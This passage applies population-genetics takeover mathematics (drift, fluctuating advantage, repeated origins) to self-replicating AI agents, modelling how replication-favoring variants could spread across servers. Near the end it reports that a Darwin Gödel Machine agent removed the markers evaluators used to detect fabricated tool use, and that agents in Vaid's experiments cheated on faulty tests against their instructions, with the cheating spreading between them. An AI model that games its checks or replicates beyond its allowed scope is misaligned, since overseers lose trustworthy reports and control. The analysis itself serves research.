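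A more general result comes from the diffusion approximation, which treats the variant's share as a continuous quantity that selection pushes upward while drift jostles it at random. For a variant that starts as one agent in a large population, the version in Pontz and colleagues reduces to

mean time ≈ (2/s) ∫₀¹ sinh(Nsx) sinh(Ns(1−x)) / [x(1−x) sinh(Ns)] dx

where sinh z = (e^z − e^(−z))/2. When Ns is large, the integral becomes ln(2Ns) + 0.577. When s goes to zero, the whole expression becomes 2N, the average time that a variant with no advantage takes to replace everyone else by luck alone. For 10,000 agents that is 20,000 generations. At s = 0.0001 the integral gives about 19,000, so the advantage hardly shortens the process at all. The deterministic formula gives 184,000, because it leaves the variant to climb by selection alone when drift would carry a successful one much faster.

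*An accurate model for genetic hitch-hiking* gives about the same limit. In its exact calculations for the Moran model, the corrected mean is very accurate until Ns, with N counted in agents, falls to about 2. Chance effects are twice as strong in that model, so the equivalent value for Wright–Fisher is about 1.

Drift also makes it harder to tell why a variant took over. The diffusion approximation puts a variant's chance of taking over at (1 − e^(−2s))/(1 − e^(−2Ns)). Among 10,000 agents, a variant with s = 0.0001 takes over about once in 4,300 attempts, compared with once in 10,000 for a variant with no advantage and once in 32,000 for one with an equally small disadvantage. If better and worse copiers arose equally often, the worse ones would account for about 12 percent of takeovers by either kind. Timing would not distinguish them either. *fixation time* (senecio7, 2020), a blogger's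 reading notes on Charlesworth's article, records that a harmful mutation that happens to take over can follow nearly the same course as a beneficial one under equally strong selection.

### Checking the theory by simulation

A Wright–Fisher simulation needs only a few lines of code:

1. Start with one variant agent among N.
2. Calculate the variant's expected share of the next generation, x(1+s)/(1+sx).
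3. Draw the actual number of variant agents from a binomial distribution, which amounts to tossing N coins that each land on "variant" with that probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the variant has either no agents or all N, and record the outcome and the number of generations.
5. Do this many thousands of times. The share of runs that end in a takeover estimates the survival probability, and the successful runs alone supply the mean time and its standard deviation.

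Most runs are wasted when s is small. At s = 0.01, a takeover happens about once in 51 runs.

Pontz and colleagues ran simulations of this kind in which residents also occasionally mutate into the variant. With s = 0.03, the classical diffusion result matched their simulated times very well as long as new mutations were rare. The corrected mean also performed well for s = 0.000003. Its accuracy depends more on Ns being large than on s itself, and their populations ranged up to 100 million, where Ns is 300 even at that small advantage.

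Durrett and Schweinsberg tested the deterministic (logistic) curve against simulations of the Moran model. They simulated 10,000 diploid organisms, equivalent to 20,000 agents, with s = 0.1, and adjusted the probabilities so that every run ended in a takeover. They measured how often neighboring DNA escapes being swept along with a favored gene, but did not compare takeover times. The logistic curve was off by 20 percent for the probability that one piece of DNA escapes. For the probability that two pieces merge into a common ancestor and then escape together, it gave nearly twice the simulated value (0.034 against 0.018 in one case, 0.096 against 0.055 in another). The favored gene initially spread faster in the simulations than in the logistic curve, which left less time for escape.

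These percentages are errors in ancestry, which don't apply to agents that copy themselves whole, because such agents have no neighboring DNA to lose. The timing formulas do apply to them. For 20,000 agents and s = 0.10, the deterministic takeover time is 198 generations, which is 21 percent higher than the corrected Moran mean of 164. Durrett and Schweinsberg's approximation, which allows for the random start, contains the same logarithm plus 0.577. Its worst error was 12 percent, for a population with s = 0.01, where they did only 100 runs because each took six hours. The logistic curve's errors for the same quantity ranged from 75 to 183 percent.

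In the same study, the logistic curve's estimate of the overall loss of genetic diversity came within 2.2 percent of the simulations, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled. A model of agent takeovers could likewise predict the final outcome well and still be wrong about the early growth, so checking only the final outcome is not an adequate test.

Charlesworth compared takeover times in simulations with formulas that add up the times for the random start, the deterministic middle and the random end. The formulas approximated the simulations well for most sets of parameters. According to senecio7's notes, the only sizeable deviations came in populations of 1,000 with s = 1.25, where individuals with two copies of the favored gene are 2.25 times as fit as those with none. The formulas held even in populations that small when s was around 0.2. That s measures the advantage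 of having two gene copies, so the equivalent advantage for an agent is about 0.1 if each copy contributes half.

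## Theory when the advantage changes or generations overlap

A retry instruction helps a lot when most machines are busy but hardly at all when half are free, so a 10 percent advantage this week could fall to 2 percent next month or even become a handicap. Real agents also copy themselves at different times, and their population may grow or shrink during a takeover. The log-odds method still works in these cases, usually with a change to one term.

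### Averaging a changing advantage

If the advantage is s₁ in the first generation, s₂ in the second and so on, the odds grow by a different factor each time:

odds after t generations = starting odds × (1+s₁)(1+s₂)…(1+s_t)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so ln(1+s₁) + ln(1+s₂) + … replaces t ln(1+s). The takeover ends when this sum reaches 2 ln(N−1), which is 18.42 for 10,000 agents.

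Suppose a variant's advantage alternates between +20 percent and −10 percent each generation. The average is +5 percent, but over two generations the variant's odds are multiplied by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, less than the 1.05² = 1.1025 for a constant 5 percent advantage. The log advantages, 0.182 and −0.105, average 0.0385, so the takeover needs 18.42/0.0385, or about 479 generations, compared with 378 at a constant 5 percent.

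The average log advantage is always below the average of s, by roughly half the average of s² when the swings are modest. Large swings can therefore cancel an advantage. A variant that alternates between +20 and −17 percent has an average advantage of +1.5 percent, but its share slowly shrinks because 1.2 × 0.83 is 0.996.

The order of good and bad generations doesn't change the sum, but it strongly affects whether the variant survives while it is still rare. If the +20 and −10 percent generations come in blocks of ten, a single variant agent has about a 14 percent chance of escaping early extinction if it appears at the start of a good block, and about a 3 percent chance if it appears at the start of a bad one. *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments* reports a related effect in a model where many advantageous variants compete. Variants that are sensitive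 to conditions succeed more often than steady ones with the same long-run average. Most of this difference comes from sensitive variants that arise just as a good period begins.

### Random swings

Conditions would rarely alternate on a schedule. Danino and Shnerb (2017), in *Fixation and absorption in a fluctuating environment*, studied a variant whose log advantage switches at random between s₀+γ and s₀−γ, staying at each level for δ generations on average. In their model, individuals compete in pairs, the winner copies itself and the loser dies, and N contests make up a generation. Each switch affects every agent of the variant at once, so its effect does not average out in a larger population as ordinary drift does.

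If the average log advantage s₀ is not zero and the population is large enough, the swings hardly matter, and the mean time for a successful variant is

(2/|s₀|) ln N

The vertical bars mean that only the size of s₀ matters, not its sign. A disadvantaged variant rarely takes over, but when it does, it takes as long as a variant with an equally large advantage. The same is true when the handicap is constant.

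If s₀ is zero, the time becomes

(2/3g) [ln(gN)]², where g = γ²δ/2

The square appears because the log odds change at random instead of rising steadily, and a random walk takes about four times as long to cover twice the distance. If the log advantage in a population of 10,000 agents swings between +0.2 and −0.2, staying at each level for five generations on average, g is 0.1 and the formula gives about 320 generations. (Danino and Shnerb's full expression, which keeps some smaller terms, gives about 350.) Without the swings, a successful variant with no advantage would take about 10,000 generations in the same model. The swings also raise such a variant's chance of taking over from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 145, so a fast takeover doesn't prove a lasting advantage.

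How large must a population be for the average to matter more than the swings? Danino and Shnerb put the threshold at (e^(g/s₀) − 1)/g individuals. For a variant that switches at random between +20 and −10 percent, the answer depends heavily on how long each spell lasts:

| Average length of a spell | Threshold population |
|---|---|
| 1 generation | 30 |
| 10 generations | about 130 |
| 30 generations | about 10,000 |

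So with spells of one generation, the average-based estimate works well for 10,000 agents, but with spells of 30 generations it is unreliable.

Even when the average advantage dominates, random swings between good and bad generations make the takeover time less predictable. If the variant's advantage in each generation is independently +20 or −10 percent with equal probability, the log-odds sum gives an average takeover time of 479 generations, with a standard deviation of about 80 from the swings alone. Unlike the spread caused by drift, this spread increases with population size, because takeover takes longer in a larger population and so includes more swings.

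Danino and Shnerb checked their formulas against numerical solutions of the exact equations for 100,000 individuals and found close agreement, with small deviations where gN was only 2. They also warn that the theory fails when a single spell can outlast the takeover. With a 20 percent advantage in good spells, a takeover among 10,000 agents takes only 101 generations. A variant that arose at the start of a good spell longer than that would take over before the spell ended, whatever its long-run average advantage.

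### Lineages of AI models

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) apply this kind of averaging to AI. They define a generation as one cycle of training and deploying a model, which lasts from a few months to a year. In each cycle, an AI instance either spends some of its resources on a service to humans, which they call aligned behavior, or puts all of them into its own replication. Each instance inherits its probability of aligned behavior. Aligned behavior leaves an instance with fewer offspring in normal cycles. But occasionally a shock, such as a failure of shared hardware, hits every instance at once, and humans then preferentially restore the instances that helped them.

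An appendix on the speed of selection proves a lemma about two such types. The logarithm of their ratio grows, in the long run, at the difference between their average log growth rates, and random shocks make it deviate from that line by an amount that increases with the square root of the number of generations. If the better type starts with z₀ members for each member of the other, the expected time until it catches up satisfies

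expected time ≥ ln(1/z₀) / (difference in average log growth rate)

This is the time to 50 percent, with the average log advantage replacing the constant r. It is a minimum because the better type can jump past 50 percent in a single generation instead of landing exactly on it.

The parameters of one of Lo and Zhao's simulations show how slow this can be. Shocks hit 5 percent of cycles, and alignment costs 10 percent of normal offspring. A type that is aligned half the time leaves 1.9 offspring in a normal cycle, against 1.8 for a fully aligned type, but only 0.5 against 1 in a shock. Its average log advantage is

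0.95 × ln(1.9/1.8) + 0.05 × ln(0.5/1) ≈ 0.017 per cycle

If the variant starts with one member for every hundred of the fully aligned type, it needs at least 276 cycles on average to catch up, or 69 years if a cycle lasts three months.

In that simulation, Lo and Zhao started six types in equal numbers, with aligned shares from zero to 100 percent, and followed them for 200 cycles. The first shock wiped out the type that was never aligned, because in this version of the model it could not recover without human help. Later runs of shocks temporarily favored the more aligned types, and quiet periods favored the less aligned ones. The half-aligned type, which has the highest average log growth rate, eventually became the most common.

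A second simulation measured how long a population takes to adjust after human control ends. It began with 101 evenly spaced types in equal numbers. For 40 cycles, humans cut the offspring of self-directed behavior by 30 percent and rewarded aligned behavior. Lo and Zhao then removed both measures and ran 500 random sequences of shocks under each of three sets of conditions. The median time for the population's average aligned share to come within 0.05 of its long-run optimum ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations. If one human generation spans 50 AI generations, that is 12 to 45 human generations, or very roughly 300 to 1,300 years.

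Every type was present from the start and the population had only to approach the optimum, so these figures are not takeover times from a single copy. The last part of the adjustment is slow because types near the optimum grow almost as fast as the optimum. In the six-type example, the growth rate of a type aligned 45 percent of the time would trail that of the best type by only about 0.0003 per cycle. The figures also depend on assumed shock rates and costs, which Lo and Zhao say are difficult to estimate. The types are fixed, whereas Lo and Zhao's model of inherited learning lets agents pass on what they learn. For agents that start copies of themselves within hours, the number of generations might still apply, but the conversion to centuries would not.

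### An advantage that depends on the variant's share

An advantage can also change because the variant is spreading. Suppose a variant is good at getting onto servers with a particular configuration. The first variant agents find plenty of these servers, but later ones compete mostly with other variant agents for the few that remain.

The log odds then rise quickly at first and slowly at the end. Going from one variant agent to half the population is a climb of about ln N, mostly at the starting advantage, s_start. Going from half to one remaining resident is another climb of ln N, mostly at the final advantage, s_end. The total is

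ln N × (1/s_start + 1/s_end)

If the advantage falls from 0.20 to 0.05 in a population of 100,000, this gives a takeover time of 11.51 × (5 + 20), or about 288 generations. A constant advantage at the midpoint, 0.125, would give only 184. The variant becomes the majority after about 58 generations, but the remaining residents take another 230 to disappear.

*Stochastic dynamics for adaptation and evolution of microorganisms* (Billiard, Collet and colleagues, 2018) gives this formula for bacteria that reproduce and die at any time. In its derivation, the middle stage, when both types are common, contributes only a constant that does not grow with the population. In the example, if the advantage falls in a straight line as the variant's share rises, this constant is about −21 generations (treating s as the log advantage), which reduces the total to 267.

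A variant whose advantage rises from 0.05 to 0.20 takes the same total time, but it is in the minority during the longer stage. It is also more likely to die out early. With the Poisson copying of the Wright–Fisher model, a single agent with a starting advantage of 0.05 has about a 9 percent chance of escaping early extinction, compared with 31 percent for a starting advantage of 0.20.

Billiard and colleagues also model bacteria that can pass traits to individuals other than their offspring. If each carrier converts other individuals at a rate proportional to those individuals' share of the population, and all individuals compete equally, the transfer rate adds to the variant's growth advantage. In one of their simulations, carriers had half the normal birth rate, 0.5 instead of 1 per unit of time, but a transfer rate of 0.7 gave them a net advantage of 0.2, and the trait took over. When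 transfer depended on the number of other individuals instead of their share, the two types ended up coexisting. Similarly, a set of instructions that resident agents readily adopted could spread even if it made its carriers worse at copying themselves.

#### When the takeover stalls

The formula requires an advantage that stays positive to the end. Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent frequency-dependent selection predicts mutation outcomes in complex ecological communities*, studied what happens when it does not. In their model the reactions of many other species reduce a variant's advantage as it spreads, so at share x the advantage is

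s_start − ηx

where η (the Greek letter eta) measures how strongly the variant's own success works against it. With s_start = 0.20 and η = 0.15, the advantage falls to 0.05, as in the example above, and the variant takes over. With η = 0.25 it reaches zero when the variant's share is 0.20/0.25, or 80 percent. Above that share the variant is at a disadvantage, so the share stays near 80 percent and the resident type survives.

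Either type can still die out by chance, but in a large population this takes extremely long. In this model, the time for a variant to go from its stalling share x* to complete takeover by chance grows roughly as e raised to the power Nη(1−x*)². For 100,000 agents and a stalling share of 80 percent, the exponent is 1,000, so the takeover would never finish in practice. For 100 agents the exponent is 1, and the takeover could finish fairly soon. *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* also finds that the time grows exponentially with N when two types can coexist. Li and colleagues find that if the variant's stalling share is below one half, the variant is more likely than the resident to die out in the end.

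The model was fitted to genetic data from one patient's gut bacteria, covering 17 species and 19 samples over five months. The estimated η was positive during an illness and during recovery, which implied that most of the tracked variants would coexist with their parent types. The data from before the illness did not give a confident estimate. One patient is weak evidence for how common stalling is, and nobody has comparable data on AI agents. Still, the result shows that even an accurate early growth rate cannot establish that a variant will replace the residents.

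### Copying at any hour

When agents copy themselves at different times, some lineages are on their tenth generation while others are on their seventh. It is then easier to drop generations and work with growth rates per day. Suppose resident agents double every 24 hours and variant agents every 20. Their growth rates are

resident: ln 2 / 1 day = 0.693 per day

variant: ln 2 / (20/24) day = 0.832 per day

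The difference, r, is 0.139 per day. In a population of 100,000 agents, the takeover time is 2 ln(99,999)/0.139, or about 166 days. The variant becomes the majority after 83 days.

A population that doubled every day would not stay at 100,000, so something must be removing agents. The calculation holds if agents of both types disappear at the same daily rate, for example because their servers shut down at random. A faster copier then makes more copies before it disappears. But if every agent left exactly one surviving copy in its lifetime, copying sooner would give no advantage.

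Öcal and Stumpf (2025), in *The two-clock problem in population dynamics*, give a general formula for small differences between the types:

s ≈ relative change in surviving copies − Λ × change in generation length

Λ is the growth rate of the resident population. Copying quickly is an advantage in a growing population because early copies start making their own copies sooner. In a stable population, Λ is zero and only the number of surviving copies matters.

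The same variant's share can therefore rise in one population and fall in another, depending on how fast the residents grow. Suppose the variant leaves 10 percent more surviving copies but takes four hours (a sixth of a day) longer. If the residents double daily, s is about 0.10 − 0.693/6, or −0.016, and the variant's share falls. If the residents grow by only 0.1 per day, s is about 0.10 − 0.1/6, or +0.083, and its share rises. In a shrinking population, the delay is a small advantage.

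Öcal and Stumpf illustrate the formula with a simulation of squirrels. Red squirrels breed about every six months, and six hypothetical mutants differ in litter size and breeding interval. The simulation holds the population at a fixed maximum by randomly removing the excess. The theory assumes unlimited growth, but Öcal and Stumpf report that the cap did not affect how accurately the theory predicted which mutants take over.

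#### Unequal intervals

Two types with the same average copying interval can still grow at different rates. If each agent leaves R₀ copies on average after a random interval τ, the growth rate Λ solves the Euler–Lotka equation, which Öcal and Stumpf take as their starting point:

R₀ × average of e^(−Λτ) = 1

Suppose that every resident agent is replaced by two copies after exactly 24 hours. Each variant agent is also replaced by two copies, but after either 12 hours or 36, with equal probability. The average is 24 hours for both types. For the residents Λ is 0.693 per day. For the variant, the equation becomes

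e^(−Λ/2) + e^(−3Λ/2) = 1

which gives Λ = 0.764 per day. The early copies gain more than the late ones lose because they start copying themselves sooner. The variant has a log advantage of 0.071 per day merely from being irregular, and it would take over a population of 100,000 in about 323 days, again provided that both types disappear at the same daily rate.

Lineages that copy quickly leave more descendants, so the ancestors of surviving agents copied faster than average. Measuring the variant's average interval by tracing its surviving agents back through their ancestors would therefore give 19.6 hours, not 24. Öcal and Stumpf show that this backward-looking average is the correct one for converting a difference in growth rates into an advantage per generation.

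According to Chevin, when the two types copy at different speeds, it also matters whose generation time is used. The resident's is the right unit for measuring how fast a variant spreads. The variant's own is better for estimating its chance of surviving the early stage, because survival depends on how many copies each variant agent leaves in its lifetime.

### Growing and shrinking populations during a takeover

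If the population changes size, the log odds start at about −ln N_start, when one variant agent faces the original residents. They end at about +ln N_end, when one resident is left among the final number of agents, provided that the residents do decline that far. The takeover time is therefore

(ln N_start + ln N_end) / r

With r = 0.139 per day, the takeover takes (6.9 + 13.8)/0.139, or about 150 days, if the population grows from 1,000 agents to a million during that time. It would take about 100 days in a constant population of 1,000 and about 200 days in a constant population of one million. If the population shrinks from a million to 1,000, the takeover also takes about 150 days, but the variant becomes the majority after about 100 days, compared with 50 in the growing population.

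The formula does not depend on how the population moves between the two sizes. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* reports a similar result from simulations where a mutant's spread changes how many individuals the environment can support. When selection is strong, the time to take over depends on the sizes before and after, and hardly at all on the path between them. As in a constant population, size matters only while one type is rare, and at those times the population is close to one of the two sizes. An agent variant that needed half the computing power could double the number of agents from 10,000 to 20,000. With an advantage of 10 percent per generation, this would lengthen the takeover only from 193 generations to about 200.

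Population growth also changes the variant's chance of surviving its first few generations. If the population doubles each generation and the variant leaves 2.2 copies on average while residents leave 2, its chance of surviving is 84 percent, compared with 18 percent in a constant population. These figures assume that copy numbers follow a Poisson distribution and that the doubling continues. If the population halves each generation and the variant leaves 0.55 copies on average, its line will certainly die out unless the decline stops.

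An advantage in copying speed may disappear when a growing population reaches its limit. Chevin describes two types that grow at different rates in an environment that can support the same number of either type. The faster type gains share while there is room to grow, but its advantage falls to zero as the environment fills up.

Suppose 990 residents and 10 variant agents spread into 100,000 free machines. At first, the residents double each generation and the variant multiplies by 2.2. Both slow down as the machines fill, and neither type can displace the other once all the machines are occupied. The variant's share rises from 1 percent to about 1.9 percent and stays there. For its share to rise further, the variant would also have to be better at keeping machines or taking them from other agents. Extrapolating from a growth rate measured while agents are spreading into unused machines could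 therefore wrongly predict a takeover.

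## Theory when the same variant arises repeatedly

The analysis so far has assumed that a takeover begins with one variant agent. But whatever gave one agent a retry instruction could give it to others. Let the origin rate u be the probability, per resident agent per generation, of turning into the variant or producing it. Among N residents, about Nu new variant agents appear each generation. If Nu is tiny, it may take a long time for a variant that survives to appear. If Nu is large, many variant agents start spreading at once, and (2/s) ln N overestimates the takeover time.

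### Waiting for a variant that survives

Since only about 2s of new variants survive in the Wright–Fisher model, successful ones appear at a rate of Nu × 2s per generation, and the average wait for the first one is

1/(2Nus) generations

*The pattern of genetic hitchhiking under recurrent mutation* (Hermisson and Pfaffelhuber, 2008) splits the total time into a wait and the takeover that follows. It also shows that when 2Nu is at most 1, the takeover has nearly the same average length as for a variant that arises only once, which is (2/s)[ln(2Ns) + 0.577].

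Suppose that one resident agent in a million gains the retry instruction in each generation, and that the instruction is worth s = 0.10.

| Population | Average wait | Average takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 118 | 5,118 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 164 | 664 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 210 | 260 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 256 | 261 |

The wait shrinks in proportion to the population, while the takeover lengthens only with its logarithm. For 1,000 agents the takeover formula is almost irrelevant, because 98 percent of the time passes before the successful variant exists. For a million agents the wait is negligible. (In that last row new variants join the first one early enough to matter, and Hermisson and Pfaffelhuber's fuller formula lowers the total to about 246.)

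The wait is also much harder to predict than the length of the takeover. It follows an exponential distribution, so its standard deviation equals its mean. When the mean is 500 generations, half of all waits are shorter than about 350 generations, but one in ten is longer than 1,150. The length of the takeover among the same 10,000 agents has a standard deviation of only 18 generations.

### Several origins at once

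If the same variant arises again and succeeds while the first copy is still spreading, descendants of both can take over together. Biologists call this a soft sweep, and a takeover by the descendants of one copy a hard sweep. *Population genomics of rapid adaptation by soft selective sweeps* (Messer and Petrov, 2013) gives the rule of thumb that soft sweeps are likely when the variant takes less time to arise again than to spread.

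Pennings and Hermisson (2006), in *Soft Sweeps II*, made this precise by tracing two randomly chosen variant agents (organisms, in their case) back through their ancestors. In a generation when the variant's share is x, the two lines meet in a common parent with probability 1/(Nx), because there are Nx possible parents. With probability of about 2u/x, while x is small, one of the lines instead reaches an agent that has only just turned from resident into variant. The second probability is 2Nu times the first, whatever x is. So the chance that the two agents have different origins is about

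2Nu / (1 + 2Nu)

The advantage s does not appear in this result. A bigger advantage leaves less time for further origins, but it gives each one a better chance of surviving, and the two effects nearly cancel.

According to Pennings and Hermisson, soft sweeps are rare when 2Nu is below 0.01 and almost universal when it is above 1. For 10,000 agents, these thresholds correspond to origin rates (u) of one in two million and one in 20,000. A sweep can be hard even when the variant arises many times. In one of their examples, with 2Nu = 0.01, a beneficial mutation occurs about 276 times while its first successful copy is spreading, yet most sweeps trace back to one origin because nearly all the later copies die out or arrive too late.

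A line that starts late stays smaller than earlier ones because all the lines have the same advantage. *Evidence that Adaptation in Drosophila Is Not Limited by Mutation* points out that the ratio between the sizes of two lines stays constant once both are established. At s = 0.10, a line that starts 46 generations after the first therefore stays at about a hundredth of the first line's size. When 2Nu is far above 1, so many lines start early that none of them becomes common, a pattern that *Polygenic adaptation* calls "super-soft".

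Messer and Petrov describe a clear case in HIV. Before treatment, every virus sampled from one patient had the same genetic sequence at a site involved in drug resistance. Four weeks later, resistant viruses had two different sequences there that produced the same protein, so the change had happened at least twice. Biologists disagree about how common this is elsewhere. Messer and Petrov suspect that soft sweeps are the dominant form of adaptation in many species, while Jensen (2014), in *On the unfounded enthusiasm for soft selective sweeps*, argues that the evidence from humans and fruit flies doesn't support such enthusiasm. They disagree about how large 2Nu is in nature, which doesn't affect the arithmetic above. An investigator who found the same retry instruction in agents with unrelated stored notes would have similar evidence that it arose more than once, and there might be no single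 original agent to find.

In Pontz and colleagues' approximation, a variant is certain to take over eventually once 2Nu reaches 1, because it keeps arising anew before the earlier copies can die out for good. The takeover is faster than the formula for a single origin predicts. With s = 0.03, u = 1 in 10 million and a population of 100 million, that formula gives 1,079 generations, while Hermisson and Pfaffelhuber's version for frequent origins gives 961. In Pontz and colleagues' simulations, formulas with repeated origins remained accurate where the single-origin formula overestimated the time. They also warn that a population with so many mutations will probably produce other advantageous variants, which may overtake the first before it takes over.

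### Steady conversion in a large population

When many residents turn into the variant in every generation, luck matters little, and the deterministic method works again. Copying makes the odds grow at rate s (treating s as the log advantage, which is close enough here). Conversion adds u new variant agents per resident and also removes residents at rate u, which raises the odds further. Together:

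rate of change of the odds = (s+u) × odds + u

If there are no variant agents at the start, the solution is

odds after t generations = [u/(s+u)] × (e^((s+u)t) − 1)

The variant makes up half the population when the odds reach 1. That requires e^((s+u)t) = 2 + s/u, so

time to half the population = ln(2 + s/u) / (s+u)

The formula no longer includes the population size, because ten times as many residents produce ten times as many converts. The variant's share therefore follows the same curve in a population of any size. With s = 0.10 and u = 0.001, the time is ln(102)/0.101, or about 46 generations.

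| One million agents, s = 0.10 | From one copy, no conversion | Conversion at u = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| To 50% | 138 | 46 |
| To 99% | 184 | 91 |
| To one remaining resident | 276 | 182 |

Counting time in separate generations, with ln(1+s) as the log advantage, adds about 5 percent to all these figures. Conversion saves time almost entirely before the halfway point, because it has about the same effect as starting with a share of u/s, here 1 percent or 10,000 agents, rather than with one agent. The last residents still disappear at a rate of only s+u, so the time to one remaining resident does depend on N.

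The time to reach one half depends on the logarithm of the origin rate u, so a much smaller u lengthens it only moderately. The variant needs 69 generations at u = 0.0001 and 92 at u = 0.00001. This calculation assumes a steady stream of converts, which requires 2Nu to be well above 1. Among 100 agents with u = 0.001, a convert appears only once in ten generations and its line usually dies out, so the waiting-time calculation should be used instead.

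Conversion can also spread a variant that copies no faster than the original. With s = 0 and u = 0.001, the variant reaches half the population in ln(2)/u, or 693 generations. If the variant instead has a 10 percent disadvantage, its share settles at about u/0.10, or 1 percent, where conversion adds variants as fast as selection removes them. Pontz and colleagues note that a mutation that was harmful before a population came under stress may already be fairly common when it becomes useful. If the 10 percent disadvantage became a 10 percent advantage, the variant would need about 39 generations to grow from 1 percent to half the population, instead of 46 starting from zero.

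### When variants turn back

Variant agents may also lose the difference, for instance because an update overwrites their instructions. Let each variant agent turn back into a resident with probability v per generation. Leaving out new conversions to the variant, its share changes at the rate

s x(1−x) − vx

The first term shrinks as residents become scarce, but the second grows with the variant. They balance when s(1−x) = v, which is at

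x = 1 − v/s

With s = 0.10 and v = 0.01, the variant levels off at 90 percent of the population. It spreads more slowly because its early growth rate is s−v. Starting from one agent in a million, it takes about 155 generations to reach one half, compared with 138 when no agents turn back. If v is greater than s, the variant cannot spread by copying. Adding conversions to the variant at u = 0.001 barely changes the level it reaches.

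The selection coefficient s in this calculation has to count every copy the variant makes, including those that revert to the resident type. Subtracting the reverted copies from s gives the right early growth but wrongly predicts a complete takeover, because each reversion adds an agent to the resident type. Pennings and Hermisson also note that a favored type may never become universal when the reversion rate is high.

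### What the origin rate means for software

In DNA, a given letter changes by mistake roughly once in 100 million copies, according to Hermisson and Pfaffelhuber. A variant arises much more often when many different changes have the same effect, as when damage almost anywhere in a gene switches it off. Similarly, an agent could word a retry instruction in hundreds of ways. If these wordings all give the same advantage, they count as one variant for the takeover time, and u is the sum of the rates at which they arise.

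An agent that only copies files produces almost no new variants, because computers can check that a copied file matches the original. Most of the accidental changes that do occur have no useful effect. With an origin rate of one in a trillion, a population of 10,000 agents would take an average of 500 million generations to produce a successful variant with s = 0.10.

If agents can edit their own instructions or code, the origin rate depends on how often they rewrite something and how often the result is the change in question. If one resident in a thousand writes itself a retry instruction in each generation, u is 0.001, even if every file is copied exactly. These origins would not be independent, although the formulas assume they are. Agents with identical weights may respond to the same problem in the same way, so a new firewall could prompt thousands of them to write the same workaround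 within a day. A constant u would then describe neither the burst nor the quiet months before it. Self-editing can also raise v, since an agent that can add an instruction can delete it.

### Inherited learning and directed search

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, by Lo and Zhao, compares a population that can change only through selection with populations whose members can improve what they pass on. Each individual in their model chooses between two actions. In each generation, one action succeeds for everybody, and individuals that chose the other leave no offspring. A lineage grows fastest in the long run when the share of its members choosing each action matches how often that action succeeds.

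In Lo and Zhao's numerical example, the success rate of the first action suddenly rises from 40 to 60 percent. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already chooses this action 60 percent of the time, while the rest still choose it 40 percent of the time, which lowers their growth. Lo and Zhao simulated 200,000 histories to find the average time the population takes to recover 99 percent of the lost growth.

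| Mechanism | What the unsuited lineage does in each generation | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Nothing; selection alone acts | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Learns a tenth of the remaining difference and passes it on | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one attempt | First closes up to half of the difference by trial, then learns | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten attempts | The same, keeping the best of ten trials | 3.9 |

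In the Darwinian case, the delay grows as ln(1/initial share of the suited lineage) divided by the difference in average log growth rate. That difference is 0.081 per generation, so starting from one individual in 100 million instead of one in 10,000 adds about 114 generations. In Lo and Zhao's model of humans and AI, the delay depends on initial share in much the same way, and they call it the seed penalty. With inherited learning or directed search, the average delay stays below a fixed limit however rare the suited lineage is, even if it is absent. The Darwinian case has no mutation, so without that lineage the population cannot adapt.

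The faster mechanisms nearly prevent one lineage from replacing another. As the unsuited lineage learns, the suited lineage loses its advantage. A rough calculation with the example's numbers shows that the suited lineage typically ends up only about one and a half times as common as it began. The useful behavior spreads through the population while the mix of lineages hardly changes. If resident agents can work out for themselves what makes a variant successful, the same could happen to a replication-favoring variant.

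The speed depends on assumptions that favor learning, namely that every attempt moves in the right direction and an outside evaluator always picks the best one. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The lineage then reaches the wrong behavior just as quickly, and extra attempts only speed this up. Selection still favors the suited lineage, but slowly. If learning stops at 55 percent instead of 60, the suited lineage has a log advantage of only 0.005 per generation and needs about 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to one half.

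Lo and Zhao give a real example of a faulty target from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents modify their own code and keep the versions that score well. One agent achieved a perfect score by removing the markers that evaluators used to detect fabricated tool use. Agents that edit themselves to score better on tasks are not trying to leave more copies, so their edits make a replication-favoring variant arise more often only where the two goals coincide.

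### Descendants designed by their parents

In Harris's model of AIs that design their successors, a successor may have little in common with its parent. The possible programs form a branching tree with no way back to an earlier program. Each program has a fitness, which sets how many descendants it gets, and a fixed probability of designing each possible successor.

In this model, fitness need not rise. Harris's simplest example is a single chain of programs, each of which designs one successor less fit than itself. Each generation completely replaces the last while fitness falls toward zero. A program's long-run success depends on how well its whole line of descendants multiplies, so a very fit program that designs poor successors loses to a less fit one that designs good successors.

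Harris finds that some faithful copying changes the outcome. Suppose every program has a minimum chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies like itself. If fitness has an upper limit, locked copies take over, and the population's average fitness converges to the highest value that any program in the tree can reach or approach.

Average fitness can keep rising and falling forever under the weaker condition that each program has a chance η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, because that successor may in turn produce less fit ones. If a program leaves 1.1 descendants per generation and half are as fit as itself, it can count on only 0.55 fit descendants per generation, compared with the full 1.1 for a locked copy, so its line may lose its fitness.

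By the same arithmetic, an ordinary variant with s = 0.10 gains share only if more than 91 percent of its copies inherit the difference that makes it copy faster. Agents that freely redesigned their descendants could easily fall short of that percentage.

Harris proves where such populations end up but doesn't calculate how long they take to get there. The proof does show that if one set of programs eventually grows at least as fast as b^t and all the others grow at most as fast as a^t, with b greater than a, the others' share falls at least as fast as 1/[1 + (b/a)^t]. This bound is the familiar S-curve of a takeover with a log advantage of ln(b/a).

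### Spreading without descent

Harris leaves out communication between AIs, which could spread a behavior even if no agents are copied. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents whose weights never changed. The agents got programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In one experiment, agents could read their teammates' earlier work. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

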